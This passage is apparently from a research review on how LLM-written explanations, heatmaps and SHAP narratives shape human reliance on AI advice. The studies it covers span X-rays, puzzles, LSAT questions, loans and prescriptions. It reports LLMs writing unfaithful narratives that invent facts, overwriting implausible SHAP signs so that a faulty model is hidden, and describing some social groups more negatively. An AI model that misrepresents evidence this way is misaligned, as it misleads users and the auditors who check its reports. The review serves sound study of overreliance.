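The heatmap changed people's accuracy by less than one point compared with the prediction and confidence alone. Text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The extra loss was statistically significant, but the differences in the last column were not.

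Text did better on average only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain when it was right and the loss when it was wrong would cancel at an accuracy of about 58 percent (4.8 × 0.575 ≈ 6.5 × 0.425). Below that, people would do better without the text. Participants in all four groups combined scored 75.8 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 83.3 percent.

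As in the X-ray study, people were too willing to accept poor text. When the AI was right, the advantage of text over heatmaps was more noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V tended to apply real criteria to ambiguous features and seldom invented signs of disease. For a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had called melanoma, it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but an untrained reader can't tell how much asymmetry is too much.

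Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Written explanations raised the accuracy of their first choice by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the prediction and confidence alone, but the difference between these gains was not significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

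That result is weaker than it looks because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI help, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because the students did the same task, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Medical training was not enough to protect the participants in the X-ray study.

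### Visual puzzles

Interpreting medical images takes knowledge as well as reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that anyone can in principle solve from what is on the screen. Each puzzle, from a collection called RAVEN, shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks which of eight options completes the pattern. The participants were university science and engineering students who earned money for each correct answer.

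In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

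The AI's answer increased students' accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation increased only their confidence. These results combine two kinds of explanation. In half of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided both the answer and a written explanation. In the other half, the answer came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap made by occlusion.

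The explanation did not help students catch errors either. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after they saw the explanation. But 27 students are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and they had already answered the puzzle twice by the last stage, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers.

The second experiment avoided that problem by having people answer only once. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles. One group worked without AI help and got 24.6 percent right. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was correct for six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answer, while the others also saw text from Claude, a heatmap, or the probability that DCNet gave each option. The four groups scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences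 between them.

Cohen and colleagues also counted how often students found the right answer when the AI's was wrong. This is harder than rejecting the AI's answer, because students still had to choose among seven other options. Students with text found the right answer for 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2 percent), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5 percent) for those with probabilities. The difference across the four groups was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = .055).

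This difference was again much smaller in total accuracy. Students with text accepted 84.2 percent of the correct answers and students with probabilities accepted 75.8 percent, so overall scores were about 57 percent with text and 60.5 percent with probabilities.

### Law-school logic questions

In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. Each other group also saw either its probability for each option, an explanation written by an expert, or ChatGPT-5's own explanation. The experts' explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which also used LSAT questions.

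| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Correct answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's text | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's text accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its errors. They were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent, and they did significantly better than each of the other groups. However, they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

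This is the strongest result in favor of LLM explanations among these experiments, and it is hard to attribute to agreement with an AI that is usually right. But it comes from 20 students per group and one set of ten questions, which the researchers chose for their difficulty.

### Why text helped with logic but not with puzzles

Cohen and colleagues suggest that text suits a verbal task better than a visual one. An LSAT question is a short passage with several possible answers, so readers can compare an explanation with the passage sentence by sentence. Readers checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle must turn a phrase such as "each row adds one triangle" back into shapes and look for them in the grid.

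More generally, text may help people who can check it against the case in front of them. The skin study fits this idea, since physicians could compare GPT-4V's reasons with what they knew and the public could not. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, quotes Xu as saying that for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence." The X-ray study also fits if the saliency map showed people where to look and so made the text easier to check.

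*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a classifier that links text to the image more closely, by listing the signs of melanoma it has detected and outlining each one on the photograph. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. The size of the gain didn't depend on experience, which doesn't fit the view that experts benefit more because they are better at checking explanations. But all the participants were dermatologists, so even the least experienced could probably check the outlined signs.

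The LSAT results show that being able to check an explanation isn't enough. Readers could check the experts' explanations against the passage as easily as ChatGPT-5's, but those who were given the experts' explanations scored only 55.5 percent. Bansal and colleagues had also found no significant gain from expert explanations on LSAT questions.

The two kinds of text also differed in how many answers they covered, which may explain more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to justify the best choice in three or four lines. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option, along with its confidence in each. So when Claude was wrong, students read only an argument for the wrong answer, but when ChatGPT-5 was wrong, they could also read its comment on the right answer and notice that it was more convincing. This could have produced the difference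 between the two experiments even if words and pictures were equally easy to check.

A list of alternatives doesn't always help, however. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of LLM explanation for physicians diagnosing radiology cases. Accuracy was 7.2 percent higher with step-by-step reasoning than with an answer alone, and 9.7 percent higher than with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct errors. Physicians may have gained more from reasoning they could follow from the evidence to the diagnosis than from a set of candidates.

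These results suggest that written explanations help when they contain something readers can check and when checking it lets readers tell the right answer from the wrong one. An argument for a single answer can fail to let readers do this even if every statement in it is true, as in Kayser's misleading cases. Researchers could test this directly by showing some LSAT readers ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options and others only its comment on the option it chose.

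### What else changes along with the format

None of the comparisons between text and heatmaps changed only the format:

| Experiment | Source of the predictions | Cases in the text and heatmap conditions | What the text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues, X-rays | One classifier | The same X-rays, rotated among participants | Size, severity and certainty of the finding |
| Xu and colleagues, skin photographs | One classifier | Random draws from the same 82 photographs | Named signs of disease |
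| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Claude for text, DCNet for heatmaps | Puzzles chosen separately for each condition | The logic behind the chosen answer |

The puzzle experiment is the hardest to interpret. Cohen and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 60 percent by choosing puzzles that the relevant model got right or wrong, so students with text and students with probabilities saw different models' mistakes. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's. If so, the low recovery rate of 16.2 percent would have more to do with the errors than with the text. The researchers also told Claude how many shapes were in some puzzles, because it had trouble counting them.

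The comparison between the puzzles and the LSAT questions is even less controlled, because the task, the LLM and the instructions for writing the text all differed. Also, DCNet often spread its probability over several options, while ChatGPT-5 was often nearly certain of a wrong answer, which might be why probabilities looked useful for the puzzles but not for the LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes. The comparison among the LSAT groups is better controlled, because ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions for all of them.

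Each medical study used the same classifier for both kinds of explanation, but the text and heatmaps contained different information. A heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence. Text can also describe what is there and how serious it looks, and it takes longer to read. When text increases overreliance, the cause could be its medical detail, length or confident tone, none of which a heatmap has. Xu and colleagues note that the instructions to GPT-4V in the skin study may have made its tone more confident.

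Testing the effect of format separately from that of content requires giving the same information in each format. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, did this with QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. They explained its estimates in three ways: a chart of SHAP values, a chart of occlusion values, and a list of the same occlusion values in words. In their example, a 65-year-old heavy smoker has a 31.9 percent risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. One line of the list shows that difficulty swallowing raised the risk by 30.793 percent, and the occlusion chart has a bar for the same number.

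Members of the public and medical students reported how well they understood each version and how much they trusted it. The occlusion values did better than the SHAP chart when they were written in words, but had no clear advantage when shown as a chart, even though occlusion is a simpler method. People therefore seem to prefer words even when the words add no information and no LLM wrote them. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

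### Little evidence on tables of data

QCancer uses a table of patient data, much as a lender uses an application. Few experiments on this kind of data compare LLM text with a post-hoc explanation, and the closest ones measured something else or left out one side of the comparison.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) showed clinicians a decision-support system's output alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. The clinicians accepted the system's advice most readily when they saw the clinical explanation. This doesn't show whether they made better decisions. It also doesn't show whether SHAP values or clinical explanations work better alone, because the study didn't test the clinical explanation without SHAP values.

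*From Text to Trust* (2025) used GPT-4 to write analyses of another model's recommendations, including recommendations based on tables. The analyses justified the recommendations after the fact, for cases where no explanation of the model was available. One of GPT-4's instructions described the study as "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice", a different goal from helping people spot bad advice.

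The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is closer to the loan officer's situation, because GPT-4o both made the predictions from tables and explained them. The type of explanation significantly affected how often people followed the predictions (p = .03) but not how accurate people were (p = .44). The experiment had no SHAP condition, so a lender choosing between a SHAP table and an LLM's paragraph would have to extrapolate from studies of moles and X-rays, or run a trial in which officers judge the same applications with the same predictions and only the explanation differs. Prose that an LLM writes from SHAP values would be a useful third condition, because it could present the table's content in a different form.

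## Language models that put post-hoc explanations into prose

An XAI narrative is an LLM's prose account of the explanation that SHAP or another post-hoc method computed for a classifier's prediction. It reads much like an LLM's explanation of its own answer, but an auditor can recompute the numbers behind it. XAI narratives can therefore help separate the effect of prose from that of content, as long as the LLM sticks to what the method computed.

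### From a SHAP table to a paragraph

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, generated narratives for unfavorable decisions about credit, education and employment. Their process has four steps:

1. A classifier makes a prediction from the applicant's data.
2. A program runs SHAP on the prediction and keeps the three features with the largest effects.
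3. The program builds a prompt from those SHAP values, a note on what SHAP values mean, a description of the data, the applicant's details and the typical details of accepted applicants.
4. An LLM writes the narrative.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a rejected loan applicant that the 48-month term counted most against the application, since approved applicants had asked for around 18 months on average. SHAP ranked the term first, but the 48-month and 18-month figures came from the rest of the prompt. An LLM can't write much about a bare SHAP value such as +0.135, so it needs the applicant's details, but it can also use them to make claims that SHAP doesn't support.

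The second step can instead use a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that would reverse the prediction. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, built both versions with GPT-4 and called the results XAIstories. For images, they blurred one part of the picture at a time until the classifier changed its answer. One classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile until they blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the prediction, but the missile trail is GPT-4's guess about why.

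Some systems add a fifth step, in which a second LLM grades the text. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) has two components, the Narrator and the Grader. The Narrator writes a narrative from each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) reproduces a sample input in which a living area of 2,090 square feet adds 16,382 to the predicted price of a house. The Grader scores the narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Zytek and colleagues report high scores on all four, particularly when the Narrator had a few examples to imitate, although grading remained difficult in complex domains. Accuracy and completeness concern the match between the text and the SHAP values, fluency and conciseness concern the writing, and none of the four scores measures whether a reader makes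 better decisions.

### Two write-ups of one table

Take three rows from the SHAP table for the applicant with the D3 grade, whose predicted chance of repayment was 0.61:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Effect on the predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Credit grade | D3 | −0.11 |
| Loan term | 60 months | −0.05 |
| Interest rate | 17 percent | +0.02 |

A faithful write-up might read:

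> The model estimates a 61 percent chance of full repayment. The D3 credit grade lowered this estimate the most, and the 60-month term lowered it about half as much. The 17 percent interest rate raised it slightly.

An unfaithful one might read:

> The model estimates a 61 percent chance of full repayment, mainly because the D3 grade reflects missed payments in the past. At 17 percent interest, the monthly payments would also strain the applicant's budget.

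The unfaithful version omits the loan term, which had the second-largest effect. It invents the missed payments and reports the interest rate's small positive effect as negative. It also gives a strained budget as the reason, which the table can't support, because SHAP measures how far a feature moved the prediction, not why. Many readers would still find this version more convincing than the faithful one.

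A SHAP chart can mislead if SHAP misdescribes the classifier, but it does show the values that SHAP computed. An XAI narrative can also misdescribe those values. For example, in one of the narratives that Martens and colleagues published, GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant who rents lives in their own house.

### Checking the prose against the numbers

Such errors are easier to find than unfaithful statements in a concurrent explanation, because the narrative can be checked against the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated this check. One LLM wrote a narrative about the four most important features, another extracted the rank, sign and value that the narrative gave to each, and a program compared these with the table. The check caught all 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives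 written by people.

With detailed instructions, four LLMs from 2024 gave the right sign for 96 to 99 percent of features and the right rank for 82 to 93 percent. Human writers got about 97 percent of the signs right. With a brief prompt, the LLMs' accuracy on signs fell to between 77 and 92 percent. Even at 98 percent accuracy, about 8 percent of narratives with four features would contain a wrong sign if the errors were independent.

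The researchers then reversed the signs and the ranking in the SHAP tables before giving them to the LLMs. In a reversed table, scoring goals might lower a football team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award. A faithful writer would report the reversed sign, but the LLMs wrote the original, sensible one for 15 to 31 percent of features, depending on the model. That is far more often than ordinary mistakes would explain. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that when a table is unreasonable enough, an LLM departs from its task to make the narrative more plausible.

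This tendency is worrying because implausible attributions, such as the one for the word "Posting" in Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier, often expose a bad model. An LLM that replaced them with sensible ones would hide the fault. In the loan table, an LLM would be most likely to replace the +0.02 for the interest rate. However, the experiment reversed every sign at once, which is more extreme than a single odd entry, and newer LLMs may follow the table more closely.

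Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in narratives from late 2026. Certain feature values tended to trigger these errors, so social groups in which those values were more common also had more errors. Using a more faithful LLM removed this disparity.

To test whether the LLMs treated groups differently, they also disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race in the prompt, left it out, or swapped it for another. The classifier never used these attributes, so the prediction and SHAP values stayed the same. But when the prompt disclosed them, the LLMs gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, particularly groups that have faced discrimination or are stereotyped as doing worse. Leaving the attributes out removed most of this difference. A lender with a fair classifier and correct SHAP values could therefore still send unfair explanations.

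The reasons an LLM adds are harder to check than signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked LLMs to briefly suggest why each feature mattered, but a SHAP table can't confirm these suggestions. They tried scoring the suggestions by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sentence low probability. When they made 47 suggestions less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it did not consistently rise for the suggestions that LLMs wrote to justify the reversed tables, probably because the LLMs had made even those sound plausible.

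### Easier to understand and more trusted

In surveys by Martens and colleagues, members of the public found the SHAP-based stories convincing in 93.2 percent of cases, and data scientists found them convincing in 77.8 percent. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

Another survey tested comprehension. It asked 68 people four questions about credit decisions with a story and four with a SHAP plot:

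| Question | With a story | With a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarizes the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

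The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The gain on the first is less impressive because each story ended with a summary, as the prompt required, so readers had just seen one. The second question tests understanding better because people had to predict what the model would do. However, each question was about a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from the cases. On the last question, the stories didn't change how often people agreed with the model, and the survey didn't measure whether their lending decisions were right.

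In their image survey, participants first wrote their own account of why a classifier had mislabeled a picture, then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 percent of cases when GPT-4 had been given the part of the picture that changed the prediction, and in 66.8 percent when it hadn't. Most of the stories' appeal apparently did not depend on information from the post-hoc method.

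Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested a wider range of post-hoc explanations. They showed 128 people seven kinds of visualization, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board, with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5. With text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust rose by 0.26. Understanding ratings increased for all seven visualizations, and people who seldom used XAI tools gained the most. The study did not measure decisions or test whether people had understood the charts correctly, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

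The text also contained information that the charts did not. The prompt included an instruction to report any relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, so participants read under the circuit-board heatmap that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain the prediction. Understanding also rose the most for this visualization, by 0.53 points, so part of the effect may come from the added information rather than from putting the chart into words.

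### Tests with language models as the readers

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether narratives help with a task, using LLMs in place of human judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 wrote narratives about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, then simulated readers with little background in statistics. The simulated answers can suggest what to test on people, but they are not evidence of how people would respond.

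In four of the five experiments, the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error or predicted how the forecast would change with different inputs. The narratives did not significantly change their accuracy. For example, judges classified 41.7 percent of the errors correctly when they saw the SHAP values and the model's past performance, and 39.2 percent when they also saw a narrative.

One of these experiments included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is thin, since the rise with the wrong narrative was less than a tenth of a point and just short of statistical significance (p = .051). The placebo was also a detailed account of a real forecast,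 so a judge could have mistaken it for relevant information.

The fifth experiment produced a larger effect. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with figures far outside the normal range for the season, then recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values. The judges decided whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30 percent of the resulting unreliable forecasts when shown no narrative and 15 percent when shown one. On the original data, they correctly called 95 percent of forecasts reliable without a narrative and 98 percent with one. The narratives seem to have made the judges more willing to call a forecast reliable, whether or not it was.

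A narrative could have this effect even if it reported every SHAP value correctly, because those values described a forecast based on bad data. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the LLM to explain how much a reader could trust the forecast, which a SHAP table doesn't indicate. For one ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader could reasonably trust a forecast of 175 kilowatt-hours, with a margin of 25, but the household used 208.

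### Asking questions instead of reading a chart

Conversational interfaces can answer people's questions about a prediction by putting the output of post-hoc methods into words, using either fixed templates or an LLM. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, had 20 people compare the two kinds of answer to questions about credit and diabetes predictions. The raters found the LLM's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. Experts rated the LLM's answers as less factually correct than the templates, while laypeople rated them as more correct. Even the most consistent raters in each group hardly agreed with one another about which answers were correct, so this difference is only weak evidence that laypeople mistake fluency for accuracy.

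In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 participants each judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with the prediction of a classifier that was right on seven. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use five post-hoc methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through one of four interfaces: a dashboard, a chat with scripted answers, a scripted chat that referred to the participant's own reasons, or a chat with GPT-4.

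| Shown with the prediction | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong | Wrong predictions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 62% | 57% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 29% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 67% | 23% | 87% |
| Scripted chat with the person's reasons | 85% | 64% | 26% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 63% | 11% | 93% |

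The last column is calculated from the accuracy formula in the first section. Agreement is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*w*, so agreement minus accuracy is (1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1). For the GPT-4 chat, 0.89 − 0.63 = 0.3 × (2*w* − 1), which makes *w* about 0.93. People in that group therefore accepted about 93 percent of the wrong predictions and, by the same calculation, about 87 percent of the correct ones, so they were no better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

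All four interfaces significantly increased agreement with the AI, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who chatted with GPT-4 abandoned their own correct answers significantly more often than people with the dashboard, although both groups could use the same post-hoc methods. The scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on this measure. This suggests that the LLM's way of answering, rather than conversation in general, added to the overreliance.

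The GPT-4 chat did not improve understanding either. Participants in the study by He and colleagues named the three features that had mattered most to their decisions, and their answers were compared with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the groups with the other interfaces. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. On trust, people who used the dashboard or either scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than did people who saw only its prediction, but the scripted chats did no better than the dashboard. These tests do not support the abstract's claim that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard.

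People who believed they understood the important features better, or who trusted the AI more, were less likely to keep a correct first answer (correlations of −0.29 and −0.20, respectively). He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

The comparison with GPT-4 has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, and each participant saw only three wrong predictions, two of which the classifier had made with high confidence. Participants could also ask GPT-4 anything, and some asked whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Its answer would be a second opinion on the loan, which no SHAP table or dashboard provides.

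## What people do when an answer comes with an explanation

Chatbots explain their answers even when nobody asks, so users rarely find out what they would have decided from the answer alone. Researchers can test this by deleting the explanation from an LLM's response and using the unchanged answer as the prediction-alone condition. They did this in three fairly large experiments, with trivia questions, prescriptions and proposals from health ventures. In all three, explanations made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong.

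### Trivia questions with and without an explanation

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. When participants tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation, they changed only 3 of 47 answers. Explanations, links to sources, and contradictions within an explanation seemed to affect how much people relied on ChatGPT's responses.

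The main experiment tested these features on 308 US adults recruited online. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A chatbot called Theta appeared to answer each question, but the researchers had prepared its responses in advance. Each response was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Theta was therefore right half the time, though participants didn't know this and never learned whether an answer was correct.

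ChatGPT wrote the explanations, each a single paragraph. The researchers told it which answer to defend, so these were after-the-answer justifications, but they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question. The table shows the results for responses without links:

| | Theta right, answer only | Theta right, explained | Theta wrong, answer only | Theta wrong, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
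| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. An earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, found the same.

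The third row suggests why. People rated justifications for wrong answers at 5.51 and for right answers at 5.52, so they apparently saw no difference in quality. The last row shows that explanations more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong. This may matter more outside the laboratory, where a follow-up question is one of the few ways a user can uncover a mistake.

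People did not spend significantly longer on explained answers. The average time rose by about two seconds when Theta was right and ten when it was wrong, although some explanations were well over a hundred words long. Either many participants skimmed the explanation, or reading it replaced time they would have spent thinking about the question.

### When more agreement means more correct answers

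The accuracy formula from the first section shows when this extra agreement pays off. Suppose explanations raise the acceptance of correct answers by Δ*a* and of wrong answers by Δ*w*. If the AI is right with probability *p*, accuracy changes by

*p* · Δ*a* − (1 − *p*) · Δ*w*

This is positive when *p* is greater than Δ*w* / (Δ*a* + Δ*w*). In the experiment, Δ*a* was 11.0 points and Δ*w* was 4.6 points, so the break-even point is 4.6 / 15.6, or about 29 percent. A coin toss is right half the time on a question with two possible answers, so on these figures explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI at least that accurate.

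The figure of 29 percent depends heavily on the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions from two National Geographic books of surprising facts for children, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions look right. Participants accepted 78.2 percent of Theta's wrong answers before reading any explanation, which left little room for an explanation to raise that number. On questions where people's first guesses are more often right, they would reject more of the wrong answers given without an explanation, and adding one could raise acceptance by more.

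The gap between 11.0 and 4.6 points may also be partly due to chance, since the researchers report no significant difference between how much explanations affected agreement with right answers and how much they affected agreement with wrong ones. If the two effects were equal, the break-even point would be 50 percent.

The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. A lender can lose most of the principal by approving a bad loan, but only the profit by turning down a good one. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, the break-even point becomes 5 × 4.6 / (11.0 + 5 × 4.6), or 68 percent. Many AI systems do better than that, but a lender would have to check whether its own does.

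### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources affected people differently. The first two columns below show how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how accurate people would be with an AI that was right 50 or 90 percent of the time.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
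|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. No other addition made people accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Among people who had sources, an explanation raised agreement by 6.5 points when Theta was right and 8.7 points when it was wrong. The break-even point is then about 57 percent, almost twice what it is without sources. The experiment can't establish that difference, because the three-way interaction between explanations, sources and correctness was not significant.

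Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time when they clicked a link and 24.2 percent when they didn't. Some of that gap may be because careful people are more likely both to open a source and to notice an error. The links were also better than users can count on, since they came from the search engine Perplexity and the researchers confirmed that all of them were real and relevant.

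People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though they still usually agreed. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations. Because the contradictions occurred on only three questions, something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

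### Medical students choosing a drug

Most people know little about the water content of lungs, so they may have had no good reason to doubt Theta. Medical training should make bad medical arguments easier to resist. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 clinical-year students at a medical school in Wuhan, China.

Each student worked through 15 exam cases, choosing from five possible drugs. One case asked which drug to try first for a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats. GPT-4o gave advice on every case. Half of the students saw only its recommendation, and the other half also read its reasoning. GPT-4o answered 73.4 percent of the question bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7 percent on a test without help.

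Students divided 100 points among the five drugs, once before the advice and once after, and earned more money the more accurate their division was. Accuracy here means the share of points they put on the correct drug after the advice.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| All cases | 68.0% | 71.3% | +3.3 |

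The break-even point is about 44 percent, so explanations helped on average with an AI this accurate. Still, the students would have done better to ignore their own judgment and put all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice every time, which would have given them an average of about 73 percent.

The average also combines two very different groups. Students who initially favored a wrong drug when GPT-4o was right ended with 74.6 percent of their points on the correct drug after a bare recommendation and 88.4 percent after an explained one. Other students initially favored the correct drug when GPT-4o was wrong, which is where a human check is supposed to be useful. They left 35.7 percent of their points on it after a bare recommendation and 21.3 percent after an explained one. This second group moved most of their points even without an explanation.

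Students also became surer of wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty on a scale that reaches 1 when a student puts all the points on one drug. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations raised students' certainty from 0.840 to 0.886.

They attribute this to LLMs writing equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, while readers treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Their mathematical model assumes that the explanations are equal in quality. The nearly identical ratings of Theta's justifications support that assumption, but Theta's explanations contained contradictions only when the answer was wrong, which counts against it. Explanations of wrong answers may instead be somewhat worse on average, with readers mostly failing to notice.

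The support for Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty backfires is weak. Half of the students in each group saw probabilities, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another, instead of a single recommendation. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues base their conclusion on this difference of 3.5 points, but it is about as large as its standard error, roughly 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better when GPT-4o was wrong than those who saw a single recommendation, both with explanations (11.6 against 7.3 percent) and without them (18.2 against 10.4 percent).

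The paper's economic estimates call for even more caution. It values showing explanations for all AI-assisted diagnoses at $1.82 billion a year, and showing them mainly to less competent doctors at $2.59 billion. But the stated inputs for the first figure (500 million diagnoses, an improvement of 3.3 percentage points and a cost of $11,000 per error) multiply to about $182 billion, a hundred times the published value. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate would be unreliable, because it assumes that doctors around the world respond to explanations as these students did on exam questions. The comparison between the two policies also rests on an exploratory subgroup analysis.

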